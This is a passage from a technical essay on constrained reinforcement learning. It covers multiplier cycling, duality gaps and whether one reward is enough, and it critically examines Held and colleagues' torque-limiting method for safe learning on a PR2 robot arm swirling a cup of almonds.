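After the fourth round λ is back at 2.7 and the cycle repeats. The arm swirls fast in one round out of four, so over the cycle its damage averages 0.5 and its return averages 5.5. These averages equal those of the best feasible policy, but none of the four policies is that policy. An engineer who stops training after round 2, 3 or 4 gets a needlessly slow arm, and one who stops after round 1 gets an arm that causes four times the permitted damage. A smaller step size keeps λ closer to 3, but the policy still jumps between the two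 extremes. Each switch to fast also violates the requirement that every policy along the way be feasible.

Szepesvári thinks most algorithms of this kind are wrong to update the policy quickly and λ slowly, which produces the cycle above. He suggests the reverse, so that p can move gradually to a quarter and stay there. In his simulation of a single state with two actions, only the variable with the slower updates converged. With slow policy updates, the policy still oscillated along the way and converged slowly, and he says he has seen no complete proof that the method works.

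The step size is at least easier to choose than a fixed weight. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 per cent. With the adjusting multiplier, the average ended at 70 per cent for step sizes that differed by orders of magnitude, but it did not for any of the fixed weights they tried from the same range.

### What zero duality gap means

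One might infer from a well-known theorem that, if we knew the right value of the multiplier λ in advance, we could fix λ at that value and run ordinary reinforcement learning.

For each λ, let G(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches. In the cup example:

G(λ) = 10 − 1.5λ for λ up to 3

G(λ) = 4 + 0.5λ for λ above 3

This gives 10 at λ = 0, 7 at λ = 2, 5.5 at λ = 3 and 6 at λ = 4. G(λ) is never less than the best feasible return, because the λ term in L is zero or positive for a feasible policy. The difference between the lowest value of G and the best feasible return is the *duality gap*. Here both are 5.5, so the gap is zero.

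Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that a constrained Markov decision process has the same optimal value as its Lagrangian dual if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit (Slater's condition). A limit of zero damage fails the second condition because no policy can cause less than zero damage.

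The result isn't obvious, because expected return can rise and fall in complicated ways as the policy changes. The proof uses the same shares of time as the linear programme. Given one policy that is best under a strict limit and another that is best under a loose limit, some third policy has shares halfway between theirs, so its return and damage are halfway too. The curve of the best possible return against the limit therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points. Together with Slater's condition, this shape implies that the duality gap is zero.

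For the cup, the curve is the straight line 4 + 3D_safe until it reaches 10 at a limit of 2. Its slope, 3, is the right multiplier, so relaxing the limit from 0.5 to 0.6 would add 0.3 to the expected return.

The theorem assumes that the robot can use any policy. Paternain and colleagues show that with a neural network, the gap is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the network's error in imitating an arbitrary policy. With γ = 0.95, this multiplies the error by 20. They admit that most networks in use output only the mean of a bell curve and sometimes its spread, so these networks can't imitate every policy. A bell curve over swirl speeds can't put a quarter of its probability on fast and the rest on slow without also covering the speeds in between. I suspect the theorem applies less well to real robot policies than the paper's title suggests.

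The researchers ran their own test on a small grid, where a simulated agent had to cross one of two bridges to reach a goal. The shorter route used an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99 per cent probability. When the researchers computed the exact best policy for each λ, the gap effectively vanished. With a single, approximate learning step for each λ, it shrank more slowly. When they made the agent treat many neighbouring squares as one, the gap grew, and with the coarsest grouping the agent could not learn a successful policy.

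A fixed penalty isn't sufficient even when the gap is exactly zero. The theorem equates two numbers, the lowest value of G and the best feasible return, but a robot needs a policy. At λ = 3, L is 5.5 for every p, so the best feasible policy and swirling fast every time both reach the maximum. An ordinary algorithm may return either, and at λ = 2.99 or 3.01 it returns one of the extremes. Szepesvári calls the belief that the right weight solves the problem the "scalarization fallacy". He compares it to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy does equally well on average against an opponent who plays all three at random, but only a random one is safe against an opponent who can adapt.

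A fixed penalty works when only one policy maximises L at the right multiplier λ. Suppose the arm had a continuous range of speeds, and each increase in speed added less return and more damage than the one before. Then each λ would have a single best speed, and at the right λ, the expected damage at that speed would equal the limit.

Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which no penalty weight produces the right answer. The task is to choose an angle x between 0° and 90° that makes cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x within a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is 30°, where cos x is 0.87. A penalty weight below 1 gives 90°, which breaks the limit, and a weight above 1 gives 0°, which is needlessly cautious. At exactly 1, the two ends tie and both still score better than 30°. Choosing between the ends by coin toss would bring the averages of cos x and sin x to 0.5, which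 improves on 0.87 within the same limit. This is why the theorem needs random policies. A learner that has to commit to one setting can't randomise, so the gap remains. An adjusting multiplier did find 30° in their tests, but only with a controller that damped its swings.

### The monitoring example and its remedy

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that the trouble also arises in an everyday task. A robot has to spend at least a third of its time watching each of two regions, R₁ and R₂. It should spend as much of the remaining time as possible at a base, R₀. From the base it has to move to one of the regions. From a region it can either stay or go back to the base.

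One optimal policy tosses a fair coin at every step, which gives each place a third of the robot's time. We could try to get this behaviour from a single reward by giving the robot 1 for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂. If both weights are below 1, the robot spends half its time at the base, which is the maximum possible, and leaves too little time for both regions to get a third. If either weight is above 1, the robot moves to the region with the larger weight and never leaves. If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same reward, so maximising it doesn't favour the coin-tossing policy over any other.

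Their remedy is to make the multipliers part of the state. During training, the algorithm samples many values of λ₁ and λ₂ along with the robot's positions, and the policy learns what to do for each combination. Training is therefore an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Once the robot is deployed, the update rule keeps changing the multipliers. If the robot has spent too little time in R₁, λ₁ rises until the policy sends it there, and once the robot has made up the time, λ₁ falls.

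The multiplier thus acts as a memory of how far the robot has fallen behind on each requirement. Memory can replace random choice here. A robot that repeats the sequence R₀, R₁, R₁, R₀, R₂, R₂ also spends a third of its time in each place.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, over a long enough time, a robot using this method meets every requirement with probability 1, and that its average reward falls short of the best possible by an amount that shrinks with the step size. They assume Slater's condition, bounded rewards, and measurements between updates that are each correct on average. They tested the method on a simulated agent that had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions of a square. It met the requirements in all 100 runs of 200,000 steps each.

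A policy that doesn't take λ as an input has to relearn its behaviour each time λ crosses a threshold. In the simulation of the three-place task, such a policy took about 8,000 training rounds to respond after λ₁ passed 1, and the shortfall in R₁ kept growing in the meantime.

I find the remedy more convincing for monitoring than for damage. A robot that neglects a region in the morning can make up for it in the afternoon. In the cup example, the same method would repeat the four-round cycle forever, with one damaging round and three careful ones. The long-run average damage would stay within the limit, but the careful rounds would not repair a cup that had already been broken.

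### Is one reward enough?

The difference between penalties and limits matters for an older debate about reinforcement learning. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number. In 2021 he, Silver, Singh and Precup made the related claim that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence. According to a reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), the four researchers hold that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk, and they regard methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases.

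The strongest support for the reward hypothesis comes from decision theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences between uncertain outcomes satisfy four axioms, those preferences amount to maximising the average of a single number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) adds a fifth axiom about how preferences carry over from one time step to the next, and proves that a reward for each step can express a goal exactly when the goal satisfies all five.

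A goal with a damage limit can break two of these axioms. The independence axiom requires that if A is better than B, it stays better when both are mixed in the same way with some C. Under the limit of 0.5, always swirling slowly is better than always swirling fast, because always swirling fast exceeds the limit. Now suppose the arm must swirl slowly in three runs out of four, so that the choice affects only the fourth. This reverses the preference, because choosing fast now just meets the limit and raises the return to 5.5.

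The constrained problem violates the continuity axiom, which requires that when one option ranks between two others, some random mix of those two ranks equal to it. Always slow ranks between the best feasible policy, which earns 5.5, and always fast. If always fast replaces the best feasible policy in any fraction of runs, however small, the mix exceeds the limit and ranks below always slow. With no replacement, the best feasible policy ranks above always slow, so no mix ranks equal to always slow.

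A defender of the single reward could fairly object that a limit is a poor description of what an owner wants, since an owner who accepts damage of 0.5 for a small gain in return but rejects 0.51 at any return seems confused about how bad damage is. But a limit often comes from a regulator or an insurer, and an owner can obey it without believing that damage becomes much worse just above 0.5.

Some goals that involve no limit also can't be expressed with a single reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give an example with two states and two actions, in which the robot should take a different action in each state but either pairing is acceptable. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes both actions equally good in each state, so taking the same action in both states becomes optimal too. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity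 of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, studies what several rewards can express when one can't. Bowling and colleagues accept that several rewards can express more, but point out that the extra goals always break at least one of the axioms.

Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as a reward. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) proves that a fixed reward for each state and action can't express constrained problems in general. But it also recasts such problems as a game in which one player chooses the policy and another keeps changing the reward, much as the multiplier updates do. So a single reward number can be enough at any given moment, provided it can change over time.

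Szepesvári similarly concludes that the reward hypothesis is too limiting for problems with constraints. He still recommends work on algorithms for a single reward, because methods that adjust multipliers use such an algorithm to improve the policy.

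## How did the original method keep expected damage under the limit during learning?

Held and colleagues wanted every policy to stay within the limit, which adjusting a penalty weight does not ensure. A robot needs many runs to learn to break its safety condition less often, but an engineer can immediately reduce the harm it does by weakening its motors. Their algorithm therefore starts the robot with little strength and adds more as its safety record improves.

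The controller enforces a torque limit, T_lim, by clipping. If the policy draws a torque T, the controller applies:

T′ = max(min(T, T_lim), −T_lim)

With a limit of 1 newton metre (N·m), a draw of 1.4 becomes 1, a draw of −2 becomes −1, and a draw of 0.3 stays as it is. All seven joints have the same limit.

Held and colleagues then assume that the worst damage the robot can do when it breaks its condition is proportional to the torque limit, d_max = α · T_lim, where α is a constant. Dividing D_safe by α removes the constant, and the bound p_u · d_max ≤ D_safe becomes:

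p_u · T_lim ≤ D_safe

D_safe is now in units of torque. If D_safe is 0.5 N·m, an arm with a torque limit of 1 N·m is allowed to break its condition on up to half of its steps, and an arm with a torque limit of 0.5 N·m or less is allowed to break it on every step.

### The steps of the algorithm

1. Set T_lim to a starting value, T_min, that is below D_safe. Even if the robot breaks its condition on every step, p_u is 1 and expected damage is at most T_min.
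2. Run the policy several times under this torque limit and record what happens.
3. Update the policy from these runs.
4. Calculate the unsafety rate, p_u, from the same runs.
5. Predict the next unsafety rate, p_u′, by adding two possible increases to p_u.
6. Set T_lim = D_safe / p_u′ and go back to step 2.

The prediction in step 5 is necessary because the measured p_u belongs to the old policy under the old torque limit, and both will have changed by the next run. Call the possible increase from the new torque limit Δp_limit and the one from the policy update Δp_update. Then:

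p_u′ = p_u + Δp_limit + Δp_update

The probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so adding the increases covers the case where both changes do harm.

### The increase from a new torque limit

The policy draws each torque from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, both of which depend on the state. When the algorithm raises the torque limit, draws inside the old limit come out exactly as before. Only the draws that the controller used to clip can now produce a different torque. In a given state, their probability is:

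P(clipped) = 1 − F(T_lim) + F(−T_lim)

Here T_lim is the old limit and F(x) is the probability that a draw is below x. For a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 0.6 and a torque limit of 1, the resulting probability is just under 0.10. The algorithm averages this probability over the states in the recorded runs to get Δp_limit. In effect, Held and colleagues assume that every torque that changes will make the robot break its condition.

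The formula does not include the size of the increase in T_lim. Raising the limit from 1 to 1.01 therefore adds as much to the predicted unsafety rate as raising it from 1 to 2, although the smaller change can alter a torque by at most 0.01. Held and colleagues accept this because it makes the prediction more cautious.

### The increase from a policy update

It is hard to predict how new parameters will change a neural network's output. To limit this change, Held and colleagues used an update method that *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) had introduced. The method looks for a policy that makes the more successful recorded actions more likely, while keeping the KL divergence between the old and new policies, averaged over the recorded states, at or below a constant δ.

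For two bell curves with means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same standard deviation σ, the KL divergence is (μ₁ − μ₂)² / 2σ². Setting this equal to δ gives the largest possible shift in the mean:

|μ₁ − μ₂| = σ√(2δ)

The curves cross halfway between their means, at a distance of σ√(δ/2) from each. The area under both curves consists of one tail of each beyond that point, so the overlap is 2Φ(−√(δ/2)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The rest is the share of the distribution that the update can move:

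Δp_update = 1 − 2Φ(−√(δ/2))

The standard deviation cancels out, so the result depends only on δ. For δ = 0.05, √(δ/2) is 0.158, Φ(−0.158) is about 0.437, and Δp_update is about 0.126. For δ = 0.01, Δp_update is about 0.056. Held and colleagues used the smaller cap to train the policy in simulation and the larger one to adapt it to a new setting, where they wanted it to learn quickly.

The formula also works for all seven joints at once if the cap covers their combined KL divergence, but it requires the spread of each curve to stay about the same. Achiam and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality, a general result that does not need this assumption. Under this inequality, the share that can move is at most √(δ/2), or 0.158 for δ = 0.05, so allowing for changes in spread would have required only a little more caution.

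### One iteration in numbers

Suppose D_safe is 0.5, T_lim is 1.0, and the robot broke its condition on 20 per cent of steps. With Δp_limit = 0.1 and δ = 0.05:

p_u′ = 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.126 = 0.426

T_lim = 0.5 / 0.426 ≈ 1.17

Held and colleagues let the torque limit grow by at most 5 per cent per iteration in their experiments, so the arm's limit rises from 1 to 1.05. The bound on expected damage is the unsafety rate multiplied by this limit, so it will be 0.426 × 1.05 ≈ 0.45 if the rate rises to 0.426, or 0.21 if the rate stays at 0.2.

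The next table repeats the calculation for other unsafety rates and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Measured p_u | Predicted p_u′ | T_lim from the formula | T_lim with the 5% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.276 | 1.81 | 1.05 |
| 0.20 | 0.426 | 1.17 | 1.05 |
| 0.40 | 0.626 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The cap applies only to increases, so the torque limit can fall by any amount in a single iteration. At p_u = 0.4, the bound on current damage is 0.4, within the damage limit, but the algorithm still lowers the torque limit because the next policy might be less safe.

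The 5 per cent cap makes the method slow. The simulated arm's torque limit started at 0.1 N·m and could rise to 3 N·m, which takes at least 70 iterations, or nearly an hour at 50 seconds of movement per iteration. Changing the torque limit can also slow learning, since the policy may have to adapt to each new value. To reduce this problem, Held and colleagues trained the policy in simulation under many torque limits and gave the network the current limit as an extra input.

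### How the policy learns to respect the condition

A low torque limit contains the damage but does not teach the arm to hold the cup upright. If the policy never learned to do this, p_u would stay high and the arm would stay weak. Held and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the reward:

r′ = r − λ · max(0, u(s) − u′_lim)²

Here u(s) is again the tilt of the hand, and u′_lim is the tilt at which the penalty starts. The penalty grows with the square of the excess tilt, so doubling the excess quadruples the penalty. The robot can calculate this penalty from a single state, unlike a penalty on average damage over many runs.

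Held and colleagues describe a schedule in which u′_lim starts at or below the real limit, u_lim, and rises to meet it while λ grows. The final policy should then get the highest return it can within the limit. In their tests, they set u′_lim to 0 and λ to 0.001. With angles in degrees, the penalty would be 0.1 for a 10° tilt and 0.4 for a 20° tilt, whether or not anything could spill. But a constant λ sets a fixed trade-off between reward and damage, so the argument about the final policy does not strictly apply to these tests. The choice of λ can also matter a lot. When Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with a fixed penalty, a weight of 1 led to very high constraint costs, and with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

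Even with the full schedule, the penalty keeps expected damage under the limit only at convergence. A low reward makes the arm less likely to repeat a movement that tilts the cup, but only after an update, when the almonds have already spilled.

Later work supports this. *MoDem-V2* (2023) tested a penalty for high torques in simulated manipulation tasks, with weights spanning three orders of magnitude. The penalty could reduce torque late in training, but it did not prevent a large spike when the robot began to learn from its own actions. In the hardest task, turning an object within the hand, the penalty stopped the robot from learning at all. *Grow Your Limits* (Smith, Cao and Levine, 2023) similarly found that a four-legged robot trained with a constraint on falling still had to fall many times to learn which actions caused falls.

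The torque limit does not depend on what the robot has learned. The controller clips torques as reliably at the start of the first run as it does later, so the limit provides protection during the period when the penalty provides little.

### Does less torque mean less damage?

Held and colleagues did not measure how damage depends on torque, which they said was outside the scope of their paper. A linear relationship is plausible in some cases. Ignoring friction and gravity, an arm that pushes with constant torque gains energy in proportion to the torque if it pushes through a fixed angle, but in proportion to the square of the torque if it pushes for a fixed time.

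Suppose the worst damage is really T_lim², but the algorithm uses T_lim instead. With D_safe = 0.5 and an unsafety rate of one in six, the algorithm would allow a torque limit of 3. Expected damage could then reach 9/6 = 1.5, three times the limit.

This is easy to correct if the designer knows the true relationship, because the method also works with other damage functions. If damage grows with the square of T_lim, then T_lim would be √(D_safe / p_u′), which gives 1.08 instead of 1.17 in the worked example. A designer who doesn't know the relationship can use a line steep enough that it is never below the true curve over the whole working range. For torques up to 3, the line 3 · T_lim is never below T_lim². But using this line is equivalent to dividing D_safe by 3, which keeps the arm much weaker.

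The assumption that a weaker robot does less harm is harder to correct if it is wrong. It suits the cup task fairly well, since a slow arm will probably spill less when it tips the cup, and Held and colleagues found that their arm had more trouble recovering from small errors at higher torques. But the assumed straight-line relation between torque and damage also implies that a robot with no torque does no damage, and an arm too weak to support a cup may drop it.

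Starting with low torque can be a poor precaution for a walking robot, because too little torque can itself cause a fall. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports experiments by Abdolhosseini in which simulated characters trained with torque limits between 0.6 and 1.6 times the normal value. Characters with higher limits earned more reward, and those below a certain limit could not walk. The paper suggests the opposite schedule, with high torque early so that the learner can find a good way to walk, and less later so that its movements become more natural. This advice is meant to improve the gait, not safety.

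Smith and colleagues also started cautiously with their real four-legged robot, but they limited a different quantity, the target angles that the policy chooses for the joints. At first, the policy learns to keep these angles close to a normal standing pose, though the motors can still apply enough torque to hold the robot up. The range of angles grows at every time step while a learned model predicts the robot's movements well, and shrinks by a tenth when the prediction error exceeds a threshold. Hard clipping worked poorly for this robot, so the researchers penalised angles outside the range instead. They report fewer falls than with unrestricted exploration, but do not claim a formal safety guarantee. Held and colleagues also allow other limits, such as one on speed, as long as they control how much damage an unsafe policy can do.

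The torque limit also stays the same for a whole iteration, whether the arm is moving freely or pressing against something. *SHaRe-RL* (2025) describes a robot arm for industrial assembly whose force limits are high while it moves freely and tighten as soon as its sensors detect contact. This lets the arm move faster where force is unlikely to break anything, though it would not help with almonds that spill without contact.

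The algorithm requires the starting torque to be below D_safe, but Held and colleagues could not follow this rule when they tested the method on a real PR2, a two-armed robot. Its joints had much more friction than the simulated ones and needed more torque to move, so the team started with a torque limit of 1.8 N·m while D_safe was 1.3. The first policy therefore met the damage limit only if it broke the safety condition on no more than 72 per cent of steps. That is not a demanding requirement, but the limit was no longer guaranteed for a robot that broke the condition on every step.

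### When the torque limit falls

Held and colleagues use the same formula for Δp_limit when T_lim falls. They consider this conservative because a tighter limit allows no torque that was impossible before, but it does change the probabilities of the torques. Suppose the bell curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and T_lim falls from 2 to 1. The formula counts only the draws beyond 2, about 5 per cent of the total, although the new limit alters every draw beyond 1, about 32 per cent. Some of those stronger torques may have kept the cup upright.

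The extra input to the network, the torque limit T_lim, creates a similar gap. When T_lim changes, the network may produce a different bell curve even if its parameters stay the same. Neither predicted increase includes this effect. The effect is probably small when T_lim rises, because increases are capped at 5 per cent, but decreases are not capped.

### Small changes that build up over a run

To calculate both increases, Held and colleagues assume that the next policy will visit states in the same proportions as the last one. They acknowledge that this is an approximation, and they introduced the 5 per cent cap partly to keep it reasonable. Schulman and colleagues make a similar approximation when they estimate the return of a new policy. It is accurate for very small updates, but one cannot tell from it alone how large an update can safely be.

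The trouble is that a changed action leads to a different state, which can lead to further differences. Schulman and colleagues analyse this by imagining that the old and new policies run side by side with the same random numbers. If their actions differ with probability at most α at each step (a different α from the damage constant), the probability that they have differed at least once in the first t steps can be as high as:

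1 − (1 − α)^t

For α = 0.126, this is about 0.49 after five steps, 0.74 after ten and 0.93 after twenty steps, or one second of the cup task. By the end of a ten-second run, the probability that the two policies have diverged at some point could be close to 1.

Choosing a different action from the old policy is often harmless, but it can also do more damage than the algorithm predicts. Δp_update counts each changed action as at most one unsafe step. Suppose the old policy never tilts the cup too far, and every changed action of the new one leaves the hand tilted too far for ten steps while the arm recovers. The unsafety rate could then approach 74 per cent, when Δp_update is only 12.6 per cent. This is an extreme case, since most changed actions are small variations on the old ones. *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* (2021)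 makes the related point that checking the present step is not enough, because the robot may already be unable to avoid a later violation. Its method ensures at every step that the robot still has a safe alternative.

The cap on KL divergence is also an average over states. The theory behind the update method requires a cap in every state, but Schulman and colleagues found this impractical and used the average as a heuristic. A policy can therefore stay within the cap while changing greatly in a few rare states, such as those where the hand is about to tip too far. If the new policy reaches those states more often, the average over the old policy's states is a poor guide to how it will behave there. Achiam and colleagues later derived bounds that account for the change in visited states.

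### A small sample and a cautious formula

The measured unsafety rate is only an estimate. For adaptation, Held and colleagues used batches of five runs, or 1,000 time steps, whereas Schulman and colleagues used between 50,000 and a million simulated steps per update for their swimming, hopping and walking robots. Steps within a run also resemble one another, so five runs may contain much less information than 1,000 independent steps. In the extreme case where each run has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe throughout and is otherwise entirely safe, there is a 33 per cent chance that all five runs are safe and the algorithm measures p_u as 0 when it is really 0.2. Held and colleagues report that the measured damage sometimes exceeded the limit with small batches.

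Δp_limit may also be an underestimate because its formula gives the probability that the controller clips one torque, but the arm draws seven at each step, one for each joint. If each has a 10 per cent chance of clipping, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is clipped is 52 per cent. A true worst case would have to use this larger figure, which in the worked example would raise p_u′ to about 0.85 and lower T_lim to 0.59.

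In other respects the method is much more cautious than necessary. It counts every changed torque as unsafe, even if the change is tiny or moves the hand back towards the vertical. It also allows p_u′, a probability, to exceed 1. At the initial torque limit of 0.1, 87 per cent of draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.6 are clipped. If the measured p_u is 0.5, p_u′ is about 1.5 and the formula sets T_lim to 0.33, although a limit of 0.5 would be safe under the method's assumptions.

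The allowance for policy updates also never falls to zero. With δ = 0.05, p_u′ is always at least 0.126, so T_lim can never be more than about eight times D_safe. This hardly matters for D_safe = 0.5, because the maximum is then about 4 N·m and the simulated arm was allowed only 3 N·m. But if the owner lowered D_safe to 0.1, the arm would never be allowed more than 0.8 N·m, even after months without tilting a cup too far. Reducing δ to 0.01 would raise that maximum to about 1.8 N·m, but the policy would then learn more slowly.

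These errors in opposite directions may well cancel out in practice, but the derivation does not guarantee it. The calculation therefore predicts expected damage, with a generous margin in some places and none in others, but does not prove that it will stay below D_safe. Achiam and colleagues, including Held and Abbeel, wrote in the same year that the assumptions behind the torque method restrict where it can be applied.

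## What did the tests on the PR2 robot show?

The derivation of the torque method has gaps, so the case for the method depends largely on experiments, which Held and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Robotics and Automation in May 2017. They ran most of them on a simulated PR2 and the rest on the real robot. The calculated expected damage mostly stayed under the limit, and a real arm using the method spilled fewer than half as many almonds as one without torque limits. However, the real-robot test doesn't show how much of the benefit came from adjusting the torque limit and how much came from simply having a weak arm.

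### The task and the two simulated arms

The PR2 swirled the cup with its left arm while its hand pointed straight down. Held and colleagues don't say how many degrees the hand could tilt before a time step counted as unsafe. A larger allowed angle would lower the unsafety rate without changing how the arm moved.

The researchers first trained the policy in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The policy was a neural network with three hidden layers of 64 units each. Each update used 50 runs of 200 steps, and every run began with the arm in a random position so that the policy would not depend on one starting posture.

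Held and colleagues then moved the policy to a second simulated arm. Its masses and damping (resistance to motion) were 10 to 100 times smaller, and its moments of inertia, which determine how hard a joint is to turn, were 10 times smaller. The same torque could therefore accelerate a joint about ten times as much. The policy adapted to this arm with only five runs per update. They repeated each simulated experiment with five random seeds (starting values for the random number generator).

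This is a severe test, but only of an arm that responds too strongly, whereas the real PR2 responded too weakly because of its high friction.

### Adjusted torque against a fixed 3 N·m

In the main simulated test, D_safe was 0.5 and the torque limit could rise from 0.1 to 3 N·m, while a comparison arm had a fixed limit of 3 N·m. Both arms often broke the safety condition in the first iterations. The fixed limit led to high expected damage during this period, while the adjusted one kept expected damage below 0.5. The algorithm sometimes lowered the torque limit as well as raising it.

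The "expected damage" in these results is p_u · T_lim, which Held and colleagues calculated from the hand angles and the torque limit. It is a proxy for harm, and part of the early difference follows from its definition. If both arms broke the condition on 80 per cent of steps, the fixed arm would score 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and the other 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, a thirtyfold difference due entirely to the torque limits.

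An arm with a constant torque limit of 0.5 N·m could never fail this test, because p_u cannot exceed 1. Adjusting the limit is worthwhile only if the extra torque eventually leads to a higher return. Held and colleagues conclude that the robot improves its performance. Their results cover the constraint but include no figures for return, the quantity their optimisation problem was supposed to maximise, so a reader can't tell how well either arm swirled the cup.

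The later iterations are more informative because a robot that reaches full torque within the limit must also have learned to keep its hand fairly upright. At full torque, it may break its condition on at most one step in six.

Return figures would also show whether clipping the torques made learning harder. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that it did in a more recent system, because clipping distorts how the policy's actions relate to the robot's movements. The researchers trained without torque clipping in simulation and enforced torque limits only on the real robot. Held and colleagues varied the torque limit during pre-training and found that this helped the policy adapt quickly later. The two systems use different controllers, so the newer result doesn't show that clipping made the cup task harder to learn.

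### Removing the predicted increases

Held and colleagues also removed each of the algorithm's two allowances for a rise in the unsafety rate in turn, then both together, and ran each version with five seeds. The table shows what each version would do in the earlier worked example (measured rate 0.2, allowances 0.1 and 0.126), before the 5 per cent cap on increases is applied.

| Version | Predicted unsafety rate | T_lim for D_safe = 0.5 | Result in the experiment |
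|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.426 | 1.17 | Stayed within the limit |
| No allowance for the new torque limit | 0.326 | 1.53 | Exceeded it |
| No allowance for the policy update | 0.300 | 1.67 | Exceeded it |
| Neither allowance | 0.200 | 2.50 | Exceeded it |

Held and colleagues conclude that both predictions are necessary. The results do show that the algorithm needs a safety margin. With neither prediction, the formula sets the torque limit so that the proxy equals D_safe if the unsafety rate stays the same, and any increase in that rate pushes the proxy above D_safe.

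The margin may not have to come from these two formulas. Adding a constant 0.226 to the measured rate would give the same torque limit in the worked example, and might have worked as well in the experiment. Comparing the formulas with a constant margin would have tested whether they predict anything useful or only make the method cautious enough.

### Other damage limits

Held and colleagues also ran the full method with four different values of D_safe. The algorithm adjusted the torque limit for each value, but in some trials the measured proxy exceeded D_safe. They attribute this to the randomness of the policy in small batches, and report that with larger batches the proxy stayed within D_safe in all their experiments. The paper's abstract says the method ensures that the constraint is not violated during learning, which is too strong a claim for the small batches used in most of the tests.

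The measured value can exceed the limit even when the true expected value doesn't. Suppose the torque limit is 2 N·m and the true unsafety rate is 0.2, so the proxy should be 0.4. If 30 per cent of the steps in one batch are unsafe, the measured value is 0.6 and appears to break a limit of 0.5. A batch with unusually few unsafe steps can also hide a real breach. Larger batches reduce both errors, but with 50 runs per update instead of five, the robot's arm would have to move for more than eight minutes before each change to its policy.

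### Three learning runs on the real arm

To get the real PR2 moving, Held and colleagues had to change several settings by hand. They started with a torque limit of 1.8 N·m, increased all the policy's torques by 30 per cent, and halved the policy's variance to avoid unsafe random actions. Halving the variance reduces the standard deviation by 29 per cent. If they scaled the torques after drawing them, the 30 per cent increase would have brought the standard deviation back to about 92 per cent of its original value, nearly cancelling the reduction.

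With D_safe set to 1.3, the proxy stayed below the limit in all three runs of the method, each with a different random seed.

However, the starting torque limit was higher than D_safe, so the first policy had to behave reasonably well, which was not necessary in the simulated tests. The pre-trained policy did so, and these runs are therefore evidence for it as well as for the algorithm.

Friction usually drops once a joint starts to move, so the arm may lurch at the higher starting value, even though friction absorbs some of the torque that would otherwise move the cup. The high friction also limits how far the algorithm can weaken the arm in response to unsafe behaviour. Much below 1.8 N·m, the arm might stop moving, and if it stopped with its hand upright, its unsafety rate would be zero even though it was no longer doing the task.

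Three successes are weak evidence about how often the method fails. A method that exceeded the limit in half of all learning runs would still have a one in eight chance of staying within it three times in a row.

### Counting almonds

In the last experiment, Held and colleagues filled the cup with almonds and counted how many the robot spilled. They probably avoided liquid to protect the robot's electronics, since Willow Garage's *PR2 User Manual* (2012) warns owners to keep all liquids away from the robot. In each run, the arm swirled the cup for 10,000 steps, or 8.3 minutes. The researchers did five runs with their method and five without torque limits.

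| | With the torque method | Without torque limits |
|---|---|---|
| Average almonds spilled | 7.8 | 18.2 |
| Total over five repeats | 39 | 91 |
| Average time per spilled almond | 64 seconds | 27 seconds |

The count of spilled almonds is the only direct measurement of harm in the paper. The method reduced spillage by 57 per cent, a large effect, but the arm still dropped an almond about once a minute, so it had not learned to carry a full cup safely. The true difference may be larger because, unless somebody refilled the cup, each spill lowered the level and made the next one less likely. This would have reduced the count more for the arm that spilled more.

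Held and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.05), meaning that a gap at least this large would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time if the method made no difference. They don't name the test or give the ten individual counts. If they used a two-sided rank test, which compares only the order of the results, the run with the torque method must have spilled fewer almonds than the run without it in at least 23 of the 25 possible pairings. If they used a t-test and p was only just below 0.05, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would extend from just above 0 to nearly 21 almonds. Either way, the direction of the effect is fairly credible, but its size is uncertain.

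The sample size for the almonds is five per method. The 130 spilled almonds are not independent observations, because one bad tilt can throw out several at once. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which presents a benchmark for industrial robots, gives similar advice about jobs within a run. Each job depends on the state left by earlier ones, so treating them as independent would make the results look more certain than they are.

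That is small even for robotics. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) note that practical constraints often limit evaluations of robot manipulation to between 10 and 60 trials, and that researchers often don't report whether their comparisons are statistically valid. They also warn that common tests such as Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal variances, rely on approximations that may fail with few trials.

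Counting almonds was still a good choice. Snyder and colleagues found that detailed scores can distinguish two policies with fewer trials than a record of success or failure. If every run spilled at least one almond, recording only whether anything spilled would have shown no difference between the policies.

### A weak arm or an adaptive one?

The almond test compared two arms, one with a torque limit that changed with its safety record and one with no such limit. The first arm was also much weaker, so the arms differed in two ways. At five runs per update, 10,000 steps are enough for ten updates. If the torque limit started at 1.8 N·m and grew by at most 5 per cent per update, it stayed below 3 N·m throughout.

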